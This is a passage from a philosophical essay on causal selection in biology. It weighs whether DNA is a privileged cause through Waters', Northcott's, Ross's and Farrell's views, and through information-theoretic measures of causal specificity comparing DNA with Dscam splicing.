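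One can compare the two causes without swapping molecules during synthesis, because cells copy their transfer RNAs from genes and a lasting change in the code can therefore begin with a mutation. Suppose that two codons acquire new amino acids and each reassignment counts as one step. A protein of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs of positions at which two amino acids could change, but 61 codons form only 1,830 pairs. With the same number of options for each change, altering the protein's own gene yields at least 24 times as many variants as altering the code. DNA is still the more specific cause, but by a much smaller margin than INF suggested between DNA and polymerase. The more important difference is that a new code would damage many of the cell's other proteins. The 2018 account ignores this damage unless fitness counts towards the cost of a change.

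## Whether the privilege depends on our choice of question

Weber limits which changes count because biologists want to explain how organisms live, so his case for DNA depends partly on that aim. Waters made the stronger claim that once we have chosen which effect to explain, it is a matter of fact which cause accounts for it.

Almost everyone accepts that people's interests guide which effects they ask about. A stronger view, which threatens Waters's position, is that two biologists could agree on every causal fact about a cell, and on the effect they want to explain, and still select different causes without either being mistaken. David Lewis held something like this. As Ross reports in *Causal Control* (2019), Lewis thought that we single out a cause when we have some control over it, when we approve or disapprove of it, or when we simply happen to want to discuss it. He said he had nothing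 to add about these "principles of invidious discrimination".

Gannett applies a version of this view to genes. According to the 2024 draft of *Causal selection in context*, she argues that biomedical researchers wrongly believe that genes are more tractable than environmental causes of disease, partly because the environment looks unwieldy and they want to avoid complex problems. She may be right about some research, but a biologist with a poor motive for citing a gene could still be citing the cause that accounts for the difference being explained. Northcott's objection is harder for Waters to answer because it concerns the definition of an actual difference maker rather than the quality of geneticists' reasoning.

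### The premise about populations

Waters defines an actual difference maker relative to a population, and people choose which population to study. A natural objection is that they therefore choose the cause too. In a passage that Northcott quotes, Waters replies that this "conflates the identification of a cause with the specification of an effect". Our interests influence which effects we ask about, but we don't choose what causes them.

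Northcott reconstructs the argument behind this answer as follows:

- P1: Given an actual difference in a particular population, it is a matter of fact which cause is the actual difference maker.
- P2: To specify an actual difference in a population is merely to specify an effect.
- P3: Our interests partly guide which effect we specify, but this does not make the actual difference maker a matter of interest too.
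- C1: So it is a matter of fact whether a cause is an actual difference maker.
- P4: The line between actual difference makers and other causes often matches the line between "the" cause and background conditions.
- C2: So the causal parity thesis often fails.

Northcott accepts P1, P3 and P4, and considers only the cases that suit Waters best, in which a single cause accounts for all the variation. He objects to P2. Choosing a population specifies an effect, but it also limits the values the possible causes can take, since Waters counts only values found in that population. On a theory like Woodward's, a causal claim compares one value of a cause with another. The range of values therefore helps identify the cause, so whoever chooses the population also partly chooses the cause.

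In the fly stock, one cause of eye colour is having one allele (variant) of the crucial gene rather than another. A second might be having a certain protein rather than lacking it. The gene must not encode this protein, or the protein could vary along with the allele. Both are equally causes under Woodward's theory, but only the gene meets Waters' definition, because the stock includes flies with each allele but none without the protein.

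Northcott also puts the point in terms of a space of possible values. Each cause affects eye colour over some range of values, and the flies in the stock occupy one region of the space. The actual difference makers are the causes whose ranges overlap with that region. (Strictly, the overlap has to include at least two values of the cause, or the protein would qualify, because every fly has it.) Once we have marked out the region, which causes qualify is a matter of fact. But Northcott points out that the same is true on any current theory, whatever range of values the theory admits. Waters needed a reason for admitting this range that did not depend on our interests, but the choice of a population depends on them.

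### Two stocks of flies

A second, invented stock makes this objection easier to judge. Suppose that in the first stock all the flies have the protein, but half carry the normal allele and half the mutant one. In the second, all carry the normal allele, but half lack the protein, and its absence also turns their eyes purple. In each stock, half the flies have red eyes and half have purple. The actual difference maker is the gene in the first stock and the protein in the second. If the effect is eye colour, or even an equal split between red and purple, it is the same in both stocks, and specifying it doesn't determine which cause is the actual difference maker, so P2 is false on this reading.

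Waters could reply that he meant something more particular by an effect. The differences among the flies in one stock and the differences among those in the other are two effects, just as fires in two forests are. A cigarette may have started one fire and lightning the other, but nobody infers that the causes of fires depend on our interests. On this reading P2 is true. We also don't need a separate choice to limit the values, because a factor that is the same in every fly cannot cause the differences among them.

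This reply is good for populations that biologists find, but less good for those they make. A laboratory can breed flies that differ in one gene and keep their food and temperature uniform. The gene still accounts for the differences among those flies. But if genes keep turning out to be the actual difference makers in genetics, part of the reason may be that geneticists set up populations in which they would be. Gilbert and Jorgensen made a similar complaint about laboratory worms.

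Waters can therefore answer anyone who thinks that only bias could lead a geneticist to cite the gene when explaining why these flies differ. Northcott concedes this by accepting P1, and he allows that scientists may be justified in attending only to the gene in such a case. But Waters has not shown that the gene ranks above the protein as a cause of eye colour in flies generally. Nor can he rank them for a single red-eyed fly, because its red eyes required both.

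Northcott concludes that the traditional parity thesis is untouched, whereas *Causal selection in context* concedes that actual difference making refutes Mill's version of it. They seem to disagree mainly about what the thesis means. It survives if it means that all the factors a fly needed for its red eyes are equally causes of them, but fails if it means that causes do not differ objectively, because whether a factor varies within a given stock is an objective matter.

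Waters' result for one stock may not hold for another. Woodward points out that whether a poison causes death does not depend on how often people swallow it. We value such causal claims because they carry over to places where the cause is more or less common. By contrast, the claim that a gene accounts for the differences in eye colour carries over only to stocks that vary in much the same way. Woodward thinks that different kinds of causal claim answer different questions and that no one kind is fundamental. Waters' result fits this view, since it is a factual answer to a question about differences, and people who ask other questions about the same gene may need a different answer.

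### Aims and means in medicine

Ross's position lies between Lewis's and the one Waters hoped to defend. She argues that causal selection depends on a goal, but that whether a cause serves that goal is objective. Her examples are human diseases, where the goal is control, including treatment and prevention.

On her account, researchers first choose a contrast, usually between having a disease and not having it. They then keep only the factors that would make a difference to this contrast in a living patient. Vitamin C intake is one such factor, because changing it can bring on scurvy or prevent it. Researchers exclude oxygen for the same reason as in the guinea pig example, since removing it would only kill the patient.

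If several factors remain, researchers compare the control each one offers. Lack of sleep can make people more likely to catch the flu, but doctors call the virus the cause. Targeting the virus, such as with a vaccine, gives control over most or all cases of that flu, is likely to prevent each one, and works for people with many different genes and surroundings. Targeting sleep does much worse on all three counts.

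Ross calls these kinds of control specific, probable and stable. By "specific" she means that the same factors produce all or most cases of a disease, not that the cause has many settings, so a cause that is specific in her sense can still work like an on/off switch. For example, people who carry the mutation behind Huntington's disease are almost certain to develop the disease, and cases without the mutation are unheard of. Many gene variants are causally relevant to schizophrenia, but none makes the disease highly probable, which Ross thinks partly explains why doctors do not call any of them the cause.

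She asks why, if selection is arbitrary, doctors agree so widely about the causes of scurvy, tuberculosis and Huntington's disease. Their agreement is good evidence that they are not just citing whichever cause they like, but weaker evidence that they have found the best means of control, since they share their training as well as their goals.

Her view is better supported by the fact that people can select the wrong cause. Woodward argues that, given goals such as finding the best place to intervene, people sometimes select causes they should not. He also notes that lightning and lit matches are both rare but that a match is much easier to produce. Someone who wanted to start a fire and tried to arrange for lightning would be making a mistake, but it would not be a mistake if selection only expressed a preference.

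Ross also disagrees with Gannett about what control means. On Ross's reading, Gannett thinks that success in manipulating causes guides which ones biologists select. Ross replies that doctors regard gene variants as the causes of many diseases even where nobody can change those variants in a patient. For Ross, a variant counts as a cause because the patient's condition would be different if the variant were different. This is a fair reply to Gannett, but it makes the goal of control less practical than it first sounds. A doctor who cannot change a gene gains no control over the disease by identifying that gene, so the value of identifying it must lie in understanding the disease or in treatments that may be developed later.

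Ross can also give a reason for choosing one population over another. Waters needs such a reason to answer Northcott, though his definition does not require one. Ross judges stability over the conditions in which patients actually live, and for some diseases only within one sex or age group, because those are the patients doctors want to treat. Northcott could say that the doctors' interest then helps determine the answer. Ross can agree, since she claims only that the answer is objective once the goal is set.

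On her account, whether a gene is the best cause to select depends on the goal. For someone who wants to choose among many possible proteins, DNA offers much better control than RNA polymerase does, regardless of what that person wishes were true. For other goals, the best cause may not be a gene, or there may be more than one. In phenylketonuria (PKU), the body cannot properly break down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food, and this can severely impair mental development. Ross says that scientists explain PKU by citing both a mutation and the diet, because each leads to the disease only when the other is present. In *Causal Selection and the Pathway Concept*, Ross argues more generally that scientists often select several causes together and have principled reasons for doing so.

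### When known causes shape the aims

Margaret Farrell, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, thinks Ross separates aims from causes too cleanly. She wrote *Causal selection in context*, a preprint last updated in October 2025.

Farrell first tries to show that biologists' preference for genes does not simply follow from a preference for specific causes, in Woodward's fine-grained sense. One of her cases is predation risk, a specific cause that is not a gene. The ecologists Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea exposed wood frog tadpoles to small increases in this risk, both by letting a fixed number of predators eat more prey and by letting more predators share a fixed amount of prey. The tadpoles' body measurements changed in correspondingly small steps. Schoeppner and Relyea add that wild tadpoles probably face different numbers of predators from year to year, though differences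 in food could blur the relationship.

In other cases, genes are not specific causes. As Farrell describes Huntington's disease, a person either has the mutation or does not, and either has the disease or does not, so the gene controls the disease only as a switch would. Geneticists also learn a great deal by knocking out a gene, which stops its expression altogether. They value this method as well as knockdown experiments, which give finer control by reducing expression by degrees.

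Waters can accept all of these cases. Predator density varied among the tadpoles, so his criterion correctly selects it, and he never said that only genes could meet it. He appeals to specificity only when there are several actual difference makers, and Farrell says that in Huntington's disease the mutation is the only one. Her description of the disease also depends on which effect one asks about. The mutation is a repeated stretch of DNA, and longer repeats tend to bring the disease on earlier, so the gene is a more specific cause of when symptoms begin than of whether they begin.

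PKU is a harder case for Waters, because the gene and the diet both vary. Farrell says that symptom severity varies finely with how much phenylalanine a patient eats, but only loosely with the patient's particular mutation. If so, diet is the more specific of the two actual difference makers, yet biologists still mainly cite the gene.

But this comparison involves two different questions. Nearly everyone eats phenylalanine, since it is in ordinary protein, so the mutation accounts for most of the difference between people with PKU and people without it. Among patients, who all have faulty copies of the gene, diet can account for much of the difference in severity. Calling PKU a genetic disease answers the question of why some people have it and others do not. To make her case against Waters, Farrell would have to show that biologists also put the gene first when they explain why one patient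 is more severely affected than another. The treatment, a diet low in phenylalanine, suggests that they do not. This defence could still give Northcott some support, since it depends on which people one compares.

Farrell mainly argues that scientists choose their aims partly by considering what they expect to be able to control, which depends on the tools and theories they already have. The pairing between DNA and RNA strands gave geneticists something they could exploit, and the discovery that some genes were specific causes of certain effects then influenced what they tried to explain. She also cites Helen Longino's research on the study of human behaviour, which found that scientists mostly take up the work of others who use the same approach. Farrell infers that such groups often choose an aim by choosing a kind of cause to investigate, so being genetic is already part of what they are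 looking for.

Ross herself had described influence in this direction. Different combinations of causes seem to produce different cases of Parkinson's disease, so some researchers have proposed dividing it into several diseases. They are changing the effect they want to explain because of what they have learned about its causes, which is why Ross calls selection a "back-and-forth process".

She could add that an aim's origin does not affect which causes serve it. A doctor may want to correct a gene only because gene editing exists, but that does not affect whether the correction would cure the patient. Farrell does not really dispute this, since she calls the two components of selection "conceptually separable" in her 2024 draft.

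However, this defence fails when the aim already names the kind of cause. If a group sets out to find genetic influences on aggression, then trivially it should cite genes, but we learn nothing from this about how genes compare with upbringing. Ross's account can support a privilege for genes only where people can state their aim without mentioning genes, as they can when they want to choose among many possible proteins.

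Farrell gives Weber's biologically normal interventions as another example of interdependence. She concludes from Baxter's objection to Weber that this supposedly objective standard depends on the experimental methods geneticists develop. But she conflates what is useful to biologists with what is possible in nature. Biologists' methods affect which changes they find useful, but not whether a cell in nature could survive a scrambled genetic code.

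### A biased sample of explanations

Philosophers often look for the principles of causal selection by collecting explanations that scientists admire and asking what the cited causes have in common. In *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, Franklin-Hall (2015) considers two things that such explanations leave out: background conditions, such as the oxygen in an ordinary fire, and fine physical detail, such as which oxygen molecules took part. Farrell quotes her description of biology as a "gold mine" for finding these patterns.

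Farrell thinks this method suffers from a kind of sampling bias. Many admired explanations will cite specific causes, even if specificity is no more valuable than other properties, if genetics has had better tools and more support than other approaches and its tools often exploit specific causes. Explanations that cite other kinds of cause may be rare because nobody had the means to look for them. "Philosophers cannot examine successful explanations that we do not have," she writes. On this view, philosophers settled on specificity because biologists concentrate on genes, and specificity doesn't explain that concentration.

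This warning is reasonable, but Farrell's own cases do not fit it very well. The tadpole experiment comes from ecology and does not depend on the tools of genetics, yet it also cites a specific cause, which is some evidence that biologists value specificity for its own sake. The explanation of Huntington's disease and the knockout experiments are successes of genetics, but in them the cause works like a switch. If genetics has produced many explanations of that kind, its success is not enough to explain why philosophers picked out specificity. Showing that the sample is biased, and in which direction, would require comparing explanations from fields with different tools.

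The charge also affects some accounts more than others. Woodward's argument from control does not depend on a sample of explanations. Ross's main examples are a vitamin deficiency, a bacterium and a mutation, so they do not particularly favour genes. But she deliberately focuses on diseases whose causes researchers understand fairly well and agree on. Her criteria may fit so neatly partly because she has set aside the harder cases, many of which are psychiatric disorders.

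Waters bases his conclusion that DNA accounts for the differences between RNA molecules in a bacterium on his definition and the facts about the cell, so it doesn't depend on which explanations philosophers admire. But the charge does count against his further suggestion that properties like specificity help explain why so much research concentrates on DNA. He has since given more weight to another explanation, that genes are useful tools and that genetics advances by applying its techniques to new problems. Farrell replies that a tool is useful only to people with the means to use it, and that geneticists had spent decades developing those means.

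If she is right about the tools, the number of successful genetic explanations is poor evidence that genes matter more than other causes, because biologists have not searched for the other causes with equally good tools. Her argument does not show that biologists are wrong to cite genes, and she does not claim that it does. Even if biologists looked at genes first because they had good tools for studying them, DNA may still offer the finest control over a protein's sequence.

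## Measuring specificity: DNA against splicing

Besides DNA, splicing agents have the most control over a protein's sequence. Waters and Weber both thought that DNA was much the more specific cause, but neither could say by how much. Griffiths and colleagues then proposed measuring specificity in bits, and by some of their figures splicing is more specific than DNA.

### Entropy and mutual information

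The measure comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about which value a variable will take. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty that one yes-or-no answer removes. Two tosses have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only about 0.47 bits per toss, because one can usually guess the result, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. A variable with n equally likely values has log₂ n bits, the maximum for any variable with n values.

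Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. Griffiths and colleagues define the specificity of a cause C for an effect E as the mutual information between interventions on C and the state of E:

$$I(E;\hat{C}) = H(E) - H(E\mid\hat{C})$$

The hat means an intervention has set the value of C. H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect before we know the setting, and H(E | Ĉ) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know it.

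Without the hat, the formula would also count correlations that aren't causal, such as the one between a barometer and a storm. Ordinary mutual information is also the same in both directions. A biologist can infer from an RNA sequence which DNA sequence the cell copied, but changing the RNA doesn't change the DNA. When the measure uses interventions, DNA has some specificity for RNA here, while RNA has none for DNA.

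### Four sequences and a polymerase

Griffiths and colleagues illustrate the measure with a simple model. A cell has one of four equally likely DNA sequences, and RNA polymerase is present half the time. Each DNA sequence produces a different RNA sequence if polymerase is present, and no RNA otherwise. The possible effects are therefore four RNA sequences, each with probability 1/8, and no RNA, with probability 1/2, which gives an entropy of 2 bits.

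If someone sets the DNA sequence, two equally likely outcomes remain, the matching RNA or none. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the specificity of DNA is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If someone sets the polymerase instead, the uncertainty depends on whether it is present. With polymerase, four RNA sequences are equally likely (2 bits), and without it, the outcome is certain (0 bits). The average is 1 bit, so in this model polymerase (the switch) also has a specificity of 1 bit, the same as DNA (the dial).

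The tie depends on the probabilities. If polymerase is present 90% of the time, DNA has a specificity of 1.8 bits and polymerase about 0.47. If it is present 10% of the time, polymerase still has about 0.47 bits but DNA has 0.2, because setting the sequence usually changes nothing. In general, with N equally likely sequences and polymerase present a fraction q of the time, DNA has q × log₂ N bits, while polymerase has the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

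A switch can therefore never exceed 1 bit, but a gene with many possible sequences can have hundreds of bits. Woodward's contrast between DNA and polymerase holds for realistic genes if we count all their possible sequences. The way DNA and polymerase work is not enough to establish the contrast, because neither mechanism changes with q.

### Three distributions

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the values of the cause. The positions of Woodward, Waters and Weber then correspond to three choices of distribution. INF treats every possible value as equally likely. SAD (for "specific actual difference making") uses the values found in a population, weighted by their frequency. REL uses the values that biologically normal interventions could produce.

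Suppose polymerase is always present in the model, so each DNA sequence determines an RNA sequence. The figures in the last two rows below are based on invented facts about the population and about which changes are normal.

| Measure | Probabilities of the four sequences | Specificity of DNA |
|---|---|---|
| INF | 1/4 each | 2 bits |
| SAD | 3/4 have one sequence, 1/4 have another | 0.81 bits |
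| REL | normal changes can produce three of the four, taken as equally likely | 1.58 bits |

In all three rows the same sequences yield the same RNAs. If every cell in the population had the same sequence, SAD would be 0 but INF would still be 2 bits. Saying only that DNA is more specific than some other cause is therefore incomplete.

### The fly gene *Dscam*

The strongest case for splicing is *Dscam*, a fruit fly gene for a protein on the surface of nerve cells. *The modern expansion of Dscam1 isoform diversity in Drosophila* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 alternative versions of the gene's exon 4, 48 of exon 6, 33 of exon 9 and 2 of exon 17. Splicing keeps one version of each, so the gene can yield 12 × 48 × 33 × 2 = 38,016 proteins. Each neuron makes only 10 to 50 of them. A variant binds strongly to copies of itself and weakly or not at all to others, which helps a neuron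 tell its own branches from those of its neighbours.

All the neurons in one fly's brain have the same *Dscam* gene, so if they are the population, DNA takes a single value and its SAD is 0 bits. Griffiths and colleagues treat splicing as a cause with 38,016 equally likely settings, one for each protein, so its SAD is log₂ 38,016, or 15.2 bits. Weber presents this result alongside their two vertebrate comparisons.

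| Case | Splicing | DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Fly *Dscam* in one brain: one gene with 38,016 variants | 15.2 bits | 0 bits |
| Its two human counterparts, with 3 variants each | 1.6 bits | 1 bit |
| A class of vertebrate cell adhesion molecules, in round numbers: 100 genes with 150 variants each | 7.2 bits | 6.6 bits |

In the two vertebrate cases, the DNA figure measures which gene a transcript came from, not mutation. With 100 genes, knowing the gene removes log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits of uncertainty about the product, and knowing how the cell spliced the transcript removes the remaining 7.2. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that DNA and splicing are both important determinants of diversity in this class.

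This is a fair test of Waters' view, because he too compared the transcripts within a cell when he argued that DNA is the actual difference maker in a bacterium. It shows that DNA is not always the more specific of the actual difference makers. It is much weaker evidence of how often splicing is more specific than DNA, since no single gene is known to yield more variants than *Dscam*, according to *Assessing long-distance RNA sequence connectivity via RNA-templated DNA–DNA ligation* (2015).

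### Distributed specificity

In their 2013 book *Genetics and Philosophy*, Griffiths and Stotz had already argued that DNA is not the only source of specificity. They treat specificity as a property of the product, its exact sequence out of an enormous number of possible ones, and ask what determines that sequence. Cells control which products they make by bringing together regulatory DNA sequences, proteins that act on these sequences or on the transcript, and signals from the environment, and seldom by changing the bases in their genes. Griffiths and Stotz call the result distributed specificity, because no one factor contains all the information that fixes the product.

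Farrell accepts much of this evidence but draws a different conclusion in *Causal selection in context*. For Waters, specificity belongs to the relation between one cause and one effect. Many factors can jointly fix a product even if each has only two relevant states, in which case none is specific in his sense. Griffiths and Stotz nevertheless call all of them causally specific difference makers. Farrell thinks they have shown that a gene product typically has no specific cause, rather than that it has several.

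The *Dscam* figure illustrates her point. The 15.2 bits are the sum of four choices: 3.6 bits for exon 4, 5.6 for exon 6, 5.0 for exon 9 and 1 for exon 17. In principle, 16 on/off factors would be enough to make all four choices, since they have 65,536 joint settings. Each factor has at most 1 bit of entropy, the same limit as polymerase. A high figure for "splicing" therefore doesn't require any one molecule to be highly specific.

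But a gene's sequence is also a combination of many small settings, since each position holds one of four bases and so contributes at most 2 bits. If we add up a gene's bases but count splicing factors one at a time, DNA will come out as more specific because of how we grouped the variables. Farrell could answer that the bases belong to a single molecule, whereas splicing factors are scattered through the cell. That is a real difference in where the control is located, but it gives no reason to think that a cell has less control over its proteins when that control is spread across many molecules.

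### Weber's reply

Weber welcomed the measure as the first precise definition of causal specificity, but he thought Griffiths and colleagues had compared the wrong range of values. He argued that SAD is hard to use for comparisons between contexts because it depends so heavily on how common each variant is in a chosen population. He also thought it misrepresented Waters's view, which is that a cause has to vary in the population, but once it does, its unrealised values can count towards its specificity too. On this view, DNA's unrealised values still don't count in the fly's brain, because *Dscam* does not vary there. Weber grants this and takes it as a reason to prefer REL.

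Weber begins with a coding sequence of 999 bases, which he gives as roughly the average length. It codes for a protein of 333 amino acids, and there are 20^333 possible proteins of that length. If all are equally likely, setting the sequence removes 333 × log₂ 20 bits of uncertainty, or about 1,439. (Weber prints 1,441.6.) But equally likely DNA sequences would not make all proteins equally likely, because some amino acids have six codons and others only one. If each of the 61 codons for amino acids were equally likely at every position, the figure would be about 1,378 bits.

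Weber anticipates the objection that nearly all these proteins will never exist. He therefore restricts the comparison to proteins that differ from the original at exactly two positions. There are 333 × 332 / 2 = 55,278 pairs of positions, and he allows 20 amino acids at each:

$$\log_2\left(\frac{333 \times 332}{2} \times 20^2\right) \approx 24.4 \text{ bits}$$

The count of 20 includes the original amino acid, so there are 19 alternatives and the result should be 24.25 bits. Either figure is well above the 15.2 bits for *Dscam* splicing.

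Griffiths and colleagues objected that a range like REL needs a timescale, because more changes become possible over longer periods. Weber replies that his scenario does not need evolutionary time, because two point mutations could occur within a few generations. He would count the variants that a few normal changes could have produced in the immediate ancestors of the cell or organism. This answers the objection that his range requires millions of years, but it moves the comparison from the cells of one fly to a lineage of flies. Griffiths and colleagues were asking about development, when the cells' genes are already in place.

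### Does splicing have unused potential?

To be consistent, Weber must also count the potential variation in splicing. Griffiths and colleagues argued that this exceeds the variation found in any actual population, because the splicing machinery also evolves. Weber replies that, for a given transcript, potential variation adds practically nothing to the actual variation.

Weber's argument depends on how the splicing machinery finds the places to cut. Short RNA sequences mark the start and end of each stretch to be removed, and a point inside it. Alternative splicing works because these signals recur along the transcript. If the enzymes came to recognise different signals, they would be unlikely to find a full set of them in the same transcript, and the result would then be no splicing rather than new variants. Adding or rearranging exons could produce more variants, but that would change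 the gene, which Weber wants to hold constant while varying the splicing agents.

*Dscam and DSCAM* (2009) traces the large sets of alternative exons in *Dscam* to duplications in arthropods. Dong and colleagues compared the gene in 178 insects and crustaceans and found that the number of possible versions of the protein's outer part ranges from 2,106 in the human louse to 74,646 in a species of shrimp. These totals differ because the genes contain different numbers of exons. In this case at least, evolution has changed what splicing can do largely by changing the DNA.

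However, Weber's claim that altered enzymes would produce no splicing is too strong, because altered machinery can still splice, with different results. Some tumours have mutations in the gene for a splicing factor called SF3B1. According to *Recurrent Spliceosome Mutations in Cancer* (2022), the mutant factor recognises a different signal inside the stretch to be removed and promotes the use of cryptic splice sites, which the normal machinery rarely uses. *Transcriptome Sequencing Reveals Potential Mechanism of Cryptic 3’ Splice Site Selection* (2015) reports hundreds of such sites in use in data from leukaemia, breast cancer and melanoma of the eye.

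Weber had considered cryptic sites only as the result of a mutation in the site itself or of occasional errors, which he thought would contribute little. He could reply that the tumours fail the stricter version of his normality condition, though the mutated cells survive and so seem to meet the original version.

Weber can better defend his ranking by pointing out that most of the cryptic sites were used less than 10% as often as the normal site nearby. If a gene with one product gains a second that makes up 10% of its output, the entropy of its products rises from 0 to 0.47 bits, as with the biased coin. Splicing has some unused potential, but this evidence does not suggest that it has nearly enough to change the ranking.

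### When variants are not equally likely

A more serious problem is that both sides assume equal probabilities. Weber points out that SAD should use the actual frequencies of the splice variants, and that Griffiths and colleagues treated all variants as equally common because they lacked the data. He then makes the same assumption about mutations.

Real splice variants are far from equally common. *Assessing long-distance RNA sequence connectivity via RNA-templated DNA–DNA ligation* reports that the abundance of *Dscam* transcripts spans many orders of magnitude. *Determining exon connectivity in complex mRNAs by nanopore sequencing* (2015) found that the heads of adult flies use 92 of the 93 versions of exons 4, 6 and 9. But it analysed about 16,450 reads, too few to measure how common each of the 19,008 possible combinations of those exons is.

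Biologists do calculate such entropies for simpler genes. *Entropy Measures Quantify Global Splicing Disorders in Cancer* (2008) gives the example of a gene with four splice variants. Its entropy would be 2 bits if the variants were equally frequent, but it was 1.16 bits in normal tissue from the cerebellum and 1.38 bits in tumours. *Deconvolution of expression for nascent RNA-sequencing data (DENR) highlights pre-RNA isoform diversity* (2021) uses estimated abundances in human cells to divide the entropy of finished RNAs into a part that arises when the cell makes the primary transcript and a part that later processing adds. Philosophers could use similar data to calculate SAD properly if they had grounds for treating the differences as causal.

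Unequal probabilities can reverse Weber's result. To illustrate with invented frequencies, suppose that 100 common variants make up 90% of *Dscam* transcripts, in equal shares, and that the other 37,916 share the remaining 10%. Suppose also that one in 1,000 copies of Weber's gene has two substitutions, with all the altered proteins equally likely, and that the rest are unchanged. This second assumption favors DNA, since a double mutation in a particular gene is much rarer than that over a few generations.

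| Cause | All variants equally likely | Unequal probabilities (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| *Dscam* splicing | 15.2 bits | 8.0 bits |
| DNA with two substitutions | 24.25 bits | 0.04 bits |

The DNA figure drops sharply because a guess that the sequence is unchanged would nearly always be right. The calculation is 0.011 bits for whether a copy has changed, plus 0.001 × 24.25 bits for how it has changed. The figure would reach 15.2 bits only if almost 60% of the copies carried two substitutions.

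Weber's best defence is to deny that these probabilities matter. Ferreira Ruiz provides the argument with the example of a radio dial. If turning the dial to a certain position would bring in a certain station, that remains true however unlikely anyone is to turn it there. On this view, specificity depends on what each setting would do, not on how often it occurs. Weber seems to have moved in this direction. In his later paper on biological possibility, he gives up the measure in bits, sets probabilities aside as hard to estimate and counts the variants that a cause could produce.

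The ranking still depends on which variants we count. A protein of 333 amino acids has 333 × 19 = 6,327 variants with a single substitution, or 12.6 bits if they are equally likely. That is fewer than the 38,016 variants from *Dscam* splicing. Weber gives the length of *Dscam* as about 6,000 bases, enough for 2,000 amino acids. A protein of that length has 38,000 variants with a single substitution, almost as many as splicing produces. In this case, DNA yields more variants than splicing only if we allow a second substitution.

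A single-base mutation also can't produce all 19 alternatives. Changing one base of GAG, the codon involved in sickle cell disease, can replace glutamic acid with only six other amino acids. If every codon allowed six replacements, two single-base changes in Weber's gene would yield about 2 million proteins, or 20.9 bits, instead of 20 million. This still exceeds the figure for *Dscam*, and one base change is enough to exceed the figure for a gene with three splice variants. Weber's conclusion therefore holds for most genes if we count possible variants, and for *Dscam* if we count double mutants. It doesn't hold for the actual differences between a fly's neurons, which must come from something other than the sequence of *Dscam*.

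The 15.2 bits for splicing also rest on the assumption that each of its 38,016 states determines one protein. Weber describes splicing this way, but Dong and colleagues describe the choice of variants in a neuron as probabilistic. If the same state of the splicing machinery can lead to different proteins, some uncertainty remains after an intervention sets that state, and the specificity is lower. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each state left 30 equally likely variants. The specificity would fall to 15.2 − 4.9 = 10.3 bits. If every neuron had identical machinery and chance alone accounted for the differences, it would be zero.

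Griffiths and colleagues could avoid this by defining the state of splicing as the set of cuts the machinery makes. Each state would then determine a protein, but the cause would barely differ from its effect, because a list of the exons the cell kept already describes the messenger RNA. Stegmann could again doubt whether this step is causal.

### One number for two properties

The measure also leaves out something that Woodward's condition includes. A cause has high mutual information with its effect if its settings lead to many different outcomes, but the figure does not reveal whether several settings lead to the same one. The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat argued in 2019 that a second measure is needed for how close the relation is to one-to-one. He proposed variation of information, which adds the uncertainty that remains in each direction:

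$$VI(E;\hat{C}) = H(E\mid\hat{C}) + H(\hat{C}\mid E)$$

Variation of information is zero when each setting of the cause determines one outcome and each outcome comes from one setting. A higher value means a less specific relation in this sense. Because the value also tends to grow with the number of possibilities, Bourrat divides it by the joint entropy of cause and effect when comparing different relations.

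In the model with four DNA sequences and polymerase present half the time, both causes have 1 bit of mutual information with the RNA outcome. Bourrat's normalised measure, on which lower values mean closer to one-to-one, separates them, giving 2/3 for DNA and 1/2 for polymerase. With 16 sequences the figures are 0.6 and 2/3, so DNA is now closer. The ranking changes between nine and ten sequences. A result about whether a relation is one-to-one should not, it seems, depend on the number of sequences when each still yields its own RNA if polymerase is present. It does so here because every sequence also leads to no RNA when polymerase is absent, and the measure mixes the two situations.

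Ferreira Ruiz raised a more basic problem for INF, which is that the number of states and the closeness of the mapping to one-to-one can conflict. She calls these repertoire and connectedness, and illustrates them with dials that select music for a car journey. One dial has 20 positions and 20 programmes, and another has four of each. A third has 20 positions, but 12 of them play the same programme of Genesis songs, three play the same country music and five each play something different. The table also includes an on/off switch, and gives the two measures for each device, assuming that all settings are equally likely.

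| Control | Mutual information | Variation of information |
|---|---|---|
| On/off switch | 1 bit | 0 |
| 4 positions, 4 programmes | 2 bits | 0 |
| 20 positions, 20 programmes | 4.3 bits | 0 |
| 20 positions, mostly Genesis | 1.9 bits | 2.4 bits |

Measured by mutual information, the dial that mostly plays Genesis is slightly less specific than the dial with four positions, although it offers seven programmes instead of four. Someone who gives more weight to the number of programmes would rank them the other way round. Ferreira Ruiz thinks we have no clear intuition to settle such cases, and that a single figure hides the problem.

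She also claims that mutual information misrepresents both components because it depends only on the value to which an intervention sets the cause, and not on the cause's full range. This seems mistaken, because H(E | Ĉ) is an average over all the settings, weighted by their probabilities, which is why the number and frequency of DNA sequences mattered so much above. She is right that extra settings add nothing if they only duplicate what others do, but whether that is a fault depends on what the measure is for.

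Ferreira Ruiz sees two ways forward. Philosophers could treat repertoire and connectedness as separate properties, in which case genes might be on a par with another cause in one respect but not the other. Or they could keep the combined notion and accept that it will not rank every pair of causes. Either way, she concludes, specificity may not be the best argument for or against causal parity.

DNA and *Dscam* splicing are such a pair when we count all possible sequences. DNA has by far the larger repertoire, but many DNA sequences yield the same protein. Splicing is one-to-one if each splicing state determines one protein, as Weber assumes. Bourrat's normalised measure is therefore 0 for splicing and, with the 61 codons equally likely, about 0.3 for DNA. On connectedness alone, splicing is the more specific cause.

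Woodward's argument from control gives a reason not to weigh the two components equally here. Someone who wants a particular protein is no worse off if several DNA sequences would produce it, just as a listener who wants Genesis is no worse off for having 12 positions to choose from. Control is limited when there are too few different outcomes, or when it is uncertain which outcome a setting will bring, and mutual information falls in both cases. For the purpose of control, then, the redundancy of the genetic code is no reason to rank splicing above DNA.

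## From protein sequences to whole traits

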